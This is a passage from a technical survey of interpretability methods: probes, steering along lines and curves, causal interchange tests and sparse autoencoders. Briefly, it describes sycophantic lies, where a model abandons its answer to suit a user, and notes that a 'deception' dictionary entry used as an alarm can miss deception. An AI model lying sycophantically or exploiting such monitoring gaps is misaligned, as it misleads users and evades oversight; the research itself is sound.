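### A probe needs a boundary

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property needs a flat boundary that separates the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The activations can lie on a ring, on pieces of different dimension or in scattered clumps, with or without superposition.

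A property can be readable from more than one direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B to tell true statements from false ones. They removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions were at right angles to each other, and each separated true from false statements well across all the kinds of statement used in training.

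However, the boundary has to hold for the data people apply the probe to, not just the training data. Ying and colleagues tested this with five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and two unusual kinds of lie. In sycophantic lies, the model abandoned its own answer to a science question after a user who claimed expertise preferred another. In "expectation-inverted" lies, the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so the researchers counted true statements as lies.

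They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one kind | New examples of the same kind | above 0.95 |
| Types of truth | The two kinds of lie | about 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | Types of truth | about 0.28 |

The score of 0.28 is what we would expect if the probe had partly learned plain truth with the labels swapped. A single probe trained on all the data did about as well on each kind of data as the best specialised probes. So one boundary worked for all of them, but the narrower training sets were not enough to identify it.

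Suppose, for example, that a layer represents whether a sentence is true (1 or −1) and, more strongly, whether the city and country in it belong together (2 or −2).

| Sentence | Activation | Reading of (1, 2) | Reading of (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

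The difference between the first two activations gives a probe with weights proportional to (1, 2), which gets both negated sentences wrong. A probe with weights (1, 0) gets all four sentences right, but the first two alone give no reason to prefer it.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on that task from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4–10 their AUROC on negated statements was about 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The same kind of probe handled negation well in the middle layers. High accuracy on the training task is therefore a poor guide to which layer to use.

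It is hard to predict which changes will break a probe. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), rewording medical questions in a different register left the truth direction largely intact, but switching to a different collection of exam questions broke it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long contexts and conversations with many turns.

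A change of dataset can harm a probe's performance more than a change of model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes for harmful requests, trained on base models from four families and applied to two successors of each. The relevant direction had rotated by up to 35° in the successors, yet the AUROC stayed similar. But a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks prompts, so it would stay the same if every score rose by 2, while a fixed threshold would then flag too many prompts. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful.

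### Predicting which probes transfer

Ying and colleagues also compared the weights of probes trained on different data. The ordinary cosine between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. A different measure explained 98%:

*w*ᵀ*Σv* / √(*w*ᵀ*Σw* × *v*ᵀ*Σv*)

Here *w* and *v* are the probes' weights and *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data, so directions in which the activations hardly vary have little effect on it. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 1 and 0.0001. The probes (1, 0) and (1, 10) have a cosine of only 0.1, but their readings have a correlation of 0.995. Unlike the cosine, this correlation is the same in every affine coordinate system.

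The near-perfect prediction is not very surprising, because a probe whose readings closely match those of an accurate probe must be accurate too. The measure also requires a probe trained on labelled data from the new domain, so it can be used to explain a failure but not to predict one before anyone has collected that data.

Even a probe that works in all domains may detect information the model doesn't use. When Ying and colleagues steered the model along the direction that worked as a probe in all domains, its answers got slightly worse. Steering along directions specific to one domain did raise the model's confidence in correct answers.

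### Steering needs a constant effect

Steering with a fixed vector requires that adding the vector have roughly the same effect at every activation. Let *F*(*h*) be the logit of the wanted answer minus the logit of the unwanted one when the activation is *h*. If *F*(*h*) = *w*·*h* + *c*, adding *v* changes *F* by *w*·*v* for every *h*. If *F* is curved, the change depends on *h*, and a vector that raises *F* on average can lower it on a particular prompt.

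On the weekday ring, a steering vector that works from one day can fail from another. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1 and the other days are equally spaced, so that Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78). The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding this step to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday. The vector that moves Monday forward one day therefore moves Friday back one day. Replacing the activation's position in the plane with Tuesday's position would give Tuesday from any starting day.

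Braun looked for measurements that predict when steering will fail. The experiments used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each set, the steering vector was the average difference between activations for the answer that showed the behaviour and those for the other answer. Braun measured reliability as the share of prompts on which steering didn't push the model the wrong way.

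Two measurements predicted which behaviours were easy to steer reliably.

- **Directional agreement** is the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. The differences (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0) and have an agreement of 0.98. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same average, but their agreement is only 0.32.
- **Separability** is the distance between the two groups' averages along the steering direction, divided by their typical spread. Averages that are 2 apart give a score of 2 if the spread is 1, but only 0.5 if the spread is 4.

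Both need only the training activations, so one can compute them before steering. Braun also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one vector tended to be hard to steer with the others. The difficulty therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the wording of the prompts.

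The measurements fit Braun's view that the model represents some behaviours nonlinearly, but they don't establish it. Low agreement can also come from noise around a straight direction. In the example with an agreement of 0.32, the second coordinate might have no effect on the output, in which case steering would work perfectly.

### Steering along a curve

If the problems with steering come from moving activations in straight lines, steering along a path that follows the activations should work better. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using simple questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages.

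They reduced the layer 28 activations to 64 principal components, averaged them over all questions with the same answer, and fitted a spline, a smooth curve, through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the average output probabilities, using the square root of each probability. Distances between these square roots are proportional to the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

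They used the two curves in three experiments.

1. They compared distances between answers in activation space with distances along the output curve.
2. They replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points on a path from one answer's average to another's. The path was either the fitted curve or a straight line. They then measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve.
3. They worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the output curve, and checked how closely the resulting path matched the activation curve.

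| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distances, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances, straight lines | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Straying from natural outputs, curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Straying from natural outputs, straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Match to the activation curve (*R*²), path found by search | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
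| Match to the activation curve (*R*²), straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday moved the probability through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Steering along straight lines made the probability jump between answers that aren't neighbours, and near the middle of the lines, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

The method also worked in two dimensions. Wurgaft and colleagues gave the model long sequences of arbitrary words ordered as steps on a 5 × 5 grid. After fitting a surface to the activations, they could change the model's position along one side of the grid with little effect on its position along the other.

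### How much of this depends on the curve?

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers ran both curves through the answers in their known order. Even seven orthogonal directions with no order among them would give a correlation close to 1. Every step from one day to the next would have about the same length, both in activation space and in the outputs, so both distances would grow roughly in proportion to the number of days. The researchers did not compare these results with curves run through the answers in a random order, a control that is also missing for the fitted circles of months.

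The orderly transitions have a similar explanation. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we would expect the model to name those days in turn. The natural comparison is a path of straight segments between the same averages. If that path worked as well, the results would support the order of the days but not a smooth curve. The backward search is better evidence because it didn't start from the activation curve, although the match for ages was only 0.47.

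Both paths end at the same activation, so following the curve doesn't help someone who only wants to turn Monday into Thursday. The curve matters only for intermediate changes. The experiments also replaced the activation outright, so they didn't test the usual practice of adding one vector to many different activations.

The curve may describe the finished answer, not how the model reaches it. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B combines the starting day and the number of days at layer 18, but that a circle for the answer appears at the last token only around layers 22–25. Both steps happen before layer 28. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they changed outputs directly, not intermediate steps, and that they chose concepts with a known set of answers. Refusal and sycophancy have no obvious list of values to average over or order to put them in.

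Sarfati and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by using a continuous quantity and measuring a side effect. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers, and its predictions for the next number reflected the list's mean and spread. Steering in a straight line from one mean to another also widened the spread of the predictions. Steering along a curve through the average activations changed the mean but left the spread about the same.

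An independent replication confirmed this steering result but, even with the original code, did not reproduce the reported degree of match between interpolated and trained probe directions. Both studies also predicted activations by adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the spread. The predictions were accurate near the starting point but got worse further away, which is evidence that the manifolds for these two features do not simply add.

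### Swapping one variable

A causal test is stricter than steering because the change in the output has to match the prediction of a specific algorithm. Suppose we think a model answering "What is two months after April?" stores the starting month in one part of its activations. In an interchange intervention, we also run the model on "What is six months after October?" and copy that part into the first run. If the model uses it as the algorithm describes, the answer should change to "December", two months after October.

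Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the part to copy. It replaces the activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *RR*ᵀ(*h*ₛ − *h*),

where *h*ₛ is the activation from the other prompt and the columns of *R* are *k* orthogonal directions of length 1. If *R* is the single direction (1, 0, 0), then copying from (4, 0, 7) into (1, 2, 5) gives (4, 2, 5). Gradient descent adjusts *R*, but not the model, until the swaps produce the algorithm's answers as often as possible. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test swaps that give the predicted answer.

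Feucht and colleagues used DAS to find where the addition happens. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, swapping an eight-dimensional subspace changed the starting month with more than 95% accuracy. Just after the block, this accuracy fell by about 80 percentage points, and swaps of the answer began to work.

DAS needs the variable to occupy a subspace whose contents can be replaced without disturbing anything else, but the variable can be curved inside that subspace. If weekdays form a ring in a plane, for example, swapping the activation's component in that plane moves the activation directly from one point on the ring to another, so the space in between doesn't matter. DAS fails for codes based on scale, like the one in small GRUs.

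A swap can also create an activation that the model would never produce. Suppose two features never occur together, so all activations lie on the rays (*a*, 0) and (0, *b*). Copying the second coordinate of (0, 3) into (2, 0) gives (2, 3), which is on neither ray. The model's response to (2, 3) may reveal little about how the model normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proposes training the alignment in a way that limits such deviations.

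### If any map is allowed

If some features are nonlinear, nonlinear maps seem a natural way to look for them. One can apply an invertible function *φ* to each activation, swap some coordinates of the result, and apply the inverse of *φ*. Ordinary DAS is the case where *φ* is a rotation.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this test can't distinguish between algorithms for the same task if *φ* can be any invertible function, because every such algorithm then matches every network that meets five conditions.

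1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that produces it.
4. The network is large enough, and has enough layers in sequence, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

*φ* can act as a lookup table. Because every input has its own activation, *φ* can keep enough information in each group of coordinates to identify the prompt it came from. After a swap, one group identifies the first prompt and the other identifies the second. The inverse of *φ* can then map each combination to an activation that produces the answer the algorithm predicts. *φ* and its inverse therefore carry out the algorithm's computation, and the network only needs distinct activations for different inputs and a way to produce each answer.

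The conditions are fairly mild. The second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory because a model's last step may be unable to make some tokens the most likely, but this seems rare in practice.

Experiments showed that training can find such maps, even for networks that don't meet the fifth condition. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names and picks the one that received the object. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm matched Pythia models with random weights perfectly. On another task, comparing pairs of vectors, nonlinear maps reached over 80% accuracy on a small random network.

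This creates a dilemma. Linear maps may miss nonlinear features, but with arbitrary maps a successful match is no evidence about the network.

### Replies to the dilemma

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They hold that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on the kind of map one allows, and that a match with an arbitrary map still gives control over the network on the inputs it covers. But a good explanation should also predict what the network does on new inputs, which lookup tables do badly.

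Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low on names that hadn't appeared in training. An ordinary held-out test therefore isn't enough. The test has to change something that the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as which names the sentence uses.

Feucht and colleagues trained probes on sums such as 8 + 5, then used them to change the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours, which were not in the probes' training data. But they had to make the changes ten times as strong as the natural values, so these features may not fully determine the answer.

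Wurgaft and colleagues propose fitting a curve to natural activations first and then intervening only at positions along it. Because the fit doesn't depend on whether the intervention succeeds, the curve can't be tuned to produce the right answers. The method still relies on the researcher's labels and ordering, and, like other methods, it needs a network with random weights as a control.

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues see this as partly justified, since later parts of a network can easily read linear information. The restriction is also useful when the model's representations aren't linear, because it produces a test that can fail. In Pythia-410M, an eight-layer nonlinear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, and even before training began. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model,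 and their accuracy roughly tracked the model's own performance.

A failed linear test doesn't show that the variable is absent. In a network trained to compare pairs of vectors, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, but nonlinear maps did well at all three.

### Linear maps can mislead too

Even linear maps have many free parameters. Choosing an eight-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space means setting 8 × 4,088 = 32,704 independent numbers, but Feucht and colleagues had only 288 different questions about months.

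*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can pass the test for the wrong reason, by joining a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output.

For example, suppose the first coordinate of an activation is the subject's gender, −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the model ignores it when choosing a verb. The second coordinate controls the verb, so the model writes "are" if it is positive and "is" if it is negative. "The man" is at (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" at (1, −0.5), so both correctly take "is". Copying the component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) from "the woman" into "the man" adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 0.5), so the model writes "are". Gender appears to control the verb only because copying along the diagonal also changes the second coordinate.

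The researchers found such a map in a real model, Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates. They also proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs are well enough separated along one direction and another direction controls the output. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations, so the problem can also affect ordinary distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses them.

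A false feature is more dangerous when it looks plausible. When adding 27 and 64, for example, a model might represent whether to carry a one. Rotations failed to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the slightly more flexible map found a subspace where swaps changed the answer from 91 to 81, as changing the carry should. Removing that subspace reduced the model's accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly depends on the subspace, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may still represent the carry in some other way, perhaps nonlinearly.

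Sutter and colleagues also mapped the model's output at each point in the two-dimensional space and checked where unaltered prompts lay. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the carried 1, the two groups of prompts were clearly separate, but both lay in a region where the intervention left the answer unchanged. The regions where the intervention raised or lowered the answer by 10 lay in a different direction and contained no unaltered prompts.

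## Sparse autoencoders when the geometry is wrong

Probes, steering and causal tests start from a feature the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is supposed to find features without labels, so its design includes more assumptions about what a feature is.

### The assumptions in each part

An SAE turns an activation *h* into a list of coefficients *z*, one for each dictionary entry, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

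*z* = *σ*(*Eh* + *b*)

*h*′ = *Dz* + *c*

*E* contains the encoder's weights, the columns of the decoder *D* are the dictionary's directions, and *b* and *c* are constants. The function *σ* sets most coefficients to zero and keeps the rest positive. In the original design it is a ReLU. TopK SAEs instead keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients. Training minimises the average of

|*h* − *h*′|² + *α* × penalty(*z*),

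where the penalty is usually the sum of the coefficients. TopK SAEs don't need one.

A sparse autoencoder's decoder adds up fixed directions, so it assumes that features combine by addition and have one direction each. It can't separate the tokens in a code like the one in small GRUs, where they share directions and differ in scale. The sparsity penalty assumes that few features are active at once. A component that is present in nearly every activation adds to the penalty at every token, so training may leave it out. Because coefficients can't be negative, a quantity with two opposite sides needs two dictionary entries.

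The squared error uses ordinary Euclidean distance, so it gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not the model uses them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Dan Braun and colleagues in which one such direction had no effect on the model's output beyond the first token of a text. An ordinary SAE used 593 dictionary entries for that direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

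### Capturing or tiling a curve

According to Bhalla and colleagues, an SAE captures a curve that lies in a flat *k*-dimensional subspace if a fixed set of at most *k* entries can rebuild every point on the curve to within a chosen error.

The alternative is tiling, where different entries cover different parts of the curve. In shattering, the parts barely overlap, and each entry detects one stretch. In dilution, many entries overlap, and no group of *k* entries accounts for the whole curve.

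Their recovery theorem shows that an idealised decoder captures the curve, with an error at most proportional to the SAE's, if three conditions hold. Some *k* dictionary entries must span the curve's subspace, the SAE's error must be small, and the cosine between any two dictionary directions must be below 1/(2*k* − 1) in absolute value. That limit is 1/3 for a circle, which has *k* = 2, and 1/11 for a curve that needs six dimensions, like the one for character counts.

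These conditions exclude the tiling of a circle. Among any three directions in a plane, two have a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value, so a dictionary within the limit of 1/3 can have only two directions in the circle's plane. Unlike an SAE, the idealised decoder can also use negative coefficients. With positive coefficients, two directions reach only the wedge between them, so an SAE needs at least three entries to reconstruct a circle centred on its constant *c*. The theorem shows that a dictionary of directions can in principle represent a curve compactly, but it doesn't predict what a trained SAE will do.

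### A circle with eight entries

Suppose the dictionary has eight directions in the plane of a circle of radius 1, at 0°, 45°, 90° and so on. The table compares three ways of rebuilding points on the circle.

| Entries active at once | Largest error | Variance explained | Sum of coefficients at 20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest one | 0.38 | 95% | 0.94 |
| Nearest two | 0 | 100% | 1.08 |
| All within 90° (usually four) | 0 | 100% | 1.31 |

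With one active entry, the best coefficient is the cosine of the angle between the point and the entry's direction. Replacing the circle with eight spokes in this way is called shattering, and it still explains 95% of the variance.

With four active entries, each coefficient is half the cosine. For the point at 20°, the sum is

0.47 × (1, 0) + 0.45 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.17 × (0, 1) + 0.21 × (0.71, −0.71) = (0.94, 0.34),

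which is the point itself. This is dilution. Four entries along the two axes and their opposites would rebuild the circle just as well, with at most two active at once.

The middle row has no error and a lower penalty than dilution, but an SAE's encoder can't produce it. For a point at angle *φ*, the coefficient for the entry at 0° would have to be ReLU(cos *φ* − |sin *φ*|), which a single weighted sum followed by a ReLU can't compute. The encoder can compute dilution's coefficient, which is half of cos *φ* with negative values set to zero. Dilution is therefore the easy way to get a perfect reconstruction with this dictionary.

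### What trained dictionaries do

Bhalla and colleagues first tested their theory on artificial data. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, in 128 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes. The SAEs had 512 entries, and the researchers varied how many were active from 3 to 25. They measured how well a few entries could rebuild each shape.

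Sparse autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four entries were active for each point. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared entries, and with more, each point activated many redundant entries.

However, the best score can't mean that the SAE fully captured the shapes. Each shape needs 2.6 dimensions on average, so four shapes need about ten directions to span them, but an SAE with four active entries can use only about one direction per shape. The test also falls just short of superposition as the researchers define it, because the 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, which fit within the space's 128.

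They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 or 16 entries per dimension. For concepts such as temperature, colour and years, the explained variance kept rising as they allowed more entries, and levelled off only when there were many more entries than the dimensions each curve needs. Each entry covered a limited part of a curve, and these parts overlapped. For years, most SAEs had some entries that responded to the last digit and others to the decade. The researchers conclude that current SAEs dilute curves.

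That conclusion is well supported for these concepts, but tiling isn't always a defect. The SAEs also had entries for individual days of the week. If the model has seven separate weekday states, as experiments by Gupta and colleagues suggest, one entry per day is a good description.

### Finding the entries that belong together

If a curve is spread over many entries, a researcher has to find which entries belong together, and the similarity of their directions is a poor guide. In the example with eight entries, all eight describe one circle, but opposite directions have a cosine of −1 and perpendicular ones a cosine of 0.

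Bhalla and colleagues looked instead at which entries are active together. They set *sᵢ* to 1 if entry *i* is active and −1 if not, and fitted an Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets:

*P*(*s*) ∝ exp(sum over pairs of *Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ* + sum of *hᵢsᵢ*)

Here *hᵢ* accounts for how often entry *i* is active. The coupling *Jᵢⱼ* is positive if entries *i* and *j* tend to be active together after controlling for all the others, and negative if they exclude each other. The couplings should be mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under shattering, and mixed under dilution.

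The researchers compared five measures on nine dictionary entries from Llama, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure of joint activity separated the three groups, but cosine similarity didn't. When they applied the method to a whole dictionary without labels, they found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as one they hadn't been looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts.

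A test on nine entries is small, and the researchers themselves call such grouping a workaround. Shi and colleagues object that a zero coupling indicates that two entries are independent, given the others, only if every pattern of activity is possible. TopK SAEs don't meet this condition because they always have the same number of active entries.

### The same scores on untrained networks

Heap and colleagues' comparison of trained and random Pythia models shows which SAE scores depend on what a model has learned. In one random version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of matching size. Another kept the trained token embeddings, and a third used the weights the model had before training.

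Like the explanation scores, explained variance and the cosine similarity between an activation and its reconstruction didn't clearly separate the trained models from the random ones.

One measure, the entropy of the tokens on which each dictionary entry was active, did distinguish trained models from random ones. An entry that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four has an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later features are more abstract. In random models it stayed low, so most of their easily described entries probably detected particular tokens.

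Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. Text may already consist of sparse features, which random layers preserve. If an activation is *Dz* with a sparse *z*, then multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives (*WD*)*z*, which is just as sparse in a different dictionary. Alternatively, random layers may create sparse structure themselves. In support of this, they found that even Gaussian noise became easier to rebuild from a few entries after passing through a random MLP. They leave open which effect matters more.

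A test against known facts separates trained and random models much better. Shi and colleagues describe work on chess models in which researchers rebuilt the board from SAE entries, with a score of 0.85 for a trained model and 0.01 for a random one. Linear probes scored 0.98.

The partly random SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on real models also came close to fully trained ones on tests that don't involve descriptions. They scored 0.69 on detecting a concept with the best single entry, against 0.72 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts through SAE entries. The gap was clearer, at 3–8%, when a detector could use five entries.

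### Dictionaries that depend on the random seed

An SAE starts from random weights, so a second run can produce a different dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer 7 activations, changing only the starting weights. They counted an entry as present in another run if that run had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. Stable entries were those that reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable entries were those that reappeared in at most 5%.

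| Type of SAE | Active entries | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per entry) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (trained at several sparsity levels) | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

Longer training reduced the unstable share for TopK SAEs only to about 8%. The unstable entries mattered less than the stable ones. Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many because they were active less often. They also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions, compared with 11% for stable entries.

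The individual entries changed from run to run, but they spanned a similar space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs choose different axes for the same subspace. To confirm that this can happen, they trained SAEs on artificial data in which 20 of 100 features shared a single plane. Entries for those 20 features reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs, while entries for the rest almost always reappeared.

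However, the subspace in GPT-2 has an effective dimension of about 60% of the model's 768 dimensions, so it can't correspond to one concept or a handful of small curves.

Unlike explanation scores, stability also passed the random-model control. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries fell sharply, although many entries still had convincing descriptions.

### Do SAEs beat simpler methods?

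If SAEs find a model's real features, those features should help with practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 classification datasets by comparing probes on SAE coefficients with ordinary methods such as logistic regression on the activations. The tests used conditions in which a good set of concepts should help most: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differs from the training data.

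Logistic regression did better than SAE probes on average in all four conditions. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of other methods brought no consistent gain. The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to practical usefulness.

Later results mostly agree. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) repeated the comparison on eight datasets with Gemma-2-2B, and both methods were 92.21% accurate. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a newer dictionary that outperformed earlier SAEs on the standard benchmark, SAEBench, but was only marginally better on the 113 datasets.

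Some studies did find an advantage for SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to the choice of baseline. Positive results on Gemma came from comparing SAE classifiers with probes that used only the last token's activation. SAE probes that use the whole text have a smaller advantage when ordinary probes can use it too.

The measurements also vary in quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recommends dropping two of SAEBench's scores. On one of them, 11 of 35 trained dictionaries scored higher than a dictionary made of the true features with their exact coefficients. The most reliable test was the version of probing that uses the 113 datasets, and the negative result comes from that test.

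Whether SAEs are useful for steering is a separate dispute. *AxBench* (2025) tested how well different methods make a model bring up a given concept while still writing fluently and following instructions. On its scale from 0 to 2, Shi and colleagues report 0.894 for prompting, 0.543 for a small finetuned change to the activations, 0.239 for the difference between two averages, and 0.165 for SAE entries.

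Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark had used poorly labelled entries. They labelled entries in Gemma-2-9B's dictionaries using tags from posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and kept the 50 best matches for each topic area. With these entries, SAEs performed almost as well as LoRA, a standard finetuning method, but worse than prompting.

The reply shows that a dictionary can contain much better steering vectors than *AxBench* suggested. It doesn't show that a dictionary has a good vector for any given concept, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts for which they had found one. The reply also doesn't address the probing results.

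### How much does curvature explain?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved geometry explains why SAE dictionaries change with the random seed, why steering with single entries is brittle, and why many entries are hard to describe. They also suggest that it partly explains why SAEs do poorly on probing and why some entries don't activate when their concept is present.

The argument is most convincing for steering. In the example with eight entries, adding the direction at 45° to the point at 0° gives (1.71, 0.71), which is only halfway to 45° and nearly twice as far from the centre as any point on the circle. Moving along the circle requires lowering some coefficients while raising others.

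But steering can fail for other reasons. In the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner studied features from a related kind of dictionary, which reconstructs the outputs of the MLP blocks. Two features responded to the word "green" and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was connected to later features for web colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when the question was about the code for green.

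The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 groups of three to five similar features and asked it to pick the one that would steer the model. They scored the rank it gave the right feature, with 0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 expected from guessing. The score was 0.457 with example texts alone, 0.446 after adding the words that each feature promotes, and 0.355 after also adding its connections to later features. The test covered only ten groups, but it suggests that a feature's effect depends heavily on which later features it connects to, whatever the shape of the representation.

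The evidence on seed dependence is mixed. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs, individual directions matched poorly, but the entries for a given curve described positions on it in much the same way, as their explanation predicts. However, the eight-entry circle would count as stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' test, because rotating all eight directions leaves each within 22.5° of an old one, a cosine of at least 0.92. The artificial features that changed with the seed were ordinary directions in a shared plane, so curvature isn't necessary for seed dependence either.

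Entries can also be silent when features are perfectly straight. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along *u* and "is the word *short*" along *v*, at right angles. A dictionary with entries along *u* and *v* uses both for "short", with coefficients that add up to 2. A dictionary whose second entry points along *u* + *v* instead needs only that entry, with a coefficient of 1.41, and reconstructs "short" equally well. The penalty therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the S entry is silent on "short". Shi and colleagues describe a case like this in Gemma-2-2B, where the entry for words beginning with S was silent on "short" and removing a separate entry for that word greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter.

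Poor dictionary entries can also occur without curved features, and they may partly explain why SAEs do worse than ordinary probes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built so that each feature is a direction. Shi and colleagues report that even on these activations, SAEs with good reconstruction didn't reliably have good entries. The SAEs had only 4,096 entries for 16,384 features, which may have contributed. The similar scores for trained and random networks come from what the scores measure, not from curvature.

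Curvature therefore explains why a sparse autoencoder spreads a continuous concept over many dictionary entries, and it probably contributes to brittle steering. Researchers could investigate how much it contributes to unstable or silent entries by checking whether these are more common among entries that belong to known curves.

### If features are not directions

Good reconstruction then shows that the coefficients preserve most of the information about where an activation lies, but not that the entries are the model's own units. The information they lose can also matter. With one active entry out of eight, the SAE explains 95% of the variance, but it gives the same code to points 10° to either side of an entry's direction, so it loses any distinction the model makes between them.

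An interpretable entry shows that activations in some region come from inputs with a recognisable property. An entry for the 1920s can accurately detect that decade without revealing anything about how the model represents years in general. An entry's inactivity is weaker evidence than its activity, because another entry may cover the same concept. Someone who uses a "deception" entry as an alarm could therefore miss deception that activates a different entry.

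A successful intervention depends even less on the dictionary being right. Jørgensen and Hansen set the coefficient of one entry to a chosen value *α* and add the SAE's reconstruction error back in. If *d* is the entry's direction and *z* its original coefficient, the new activation is

*h* + (*α* − *z*)*d*.

This is ordinary steering along *d*, with a strength that depends on the original coefficient. As with any steering vector, success shows only that the step works at that strength from the activations tested.

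### Dictionaries with other assumptions

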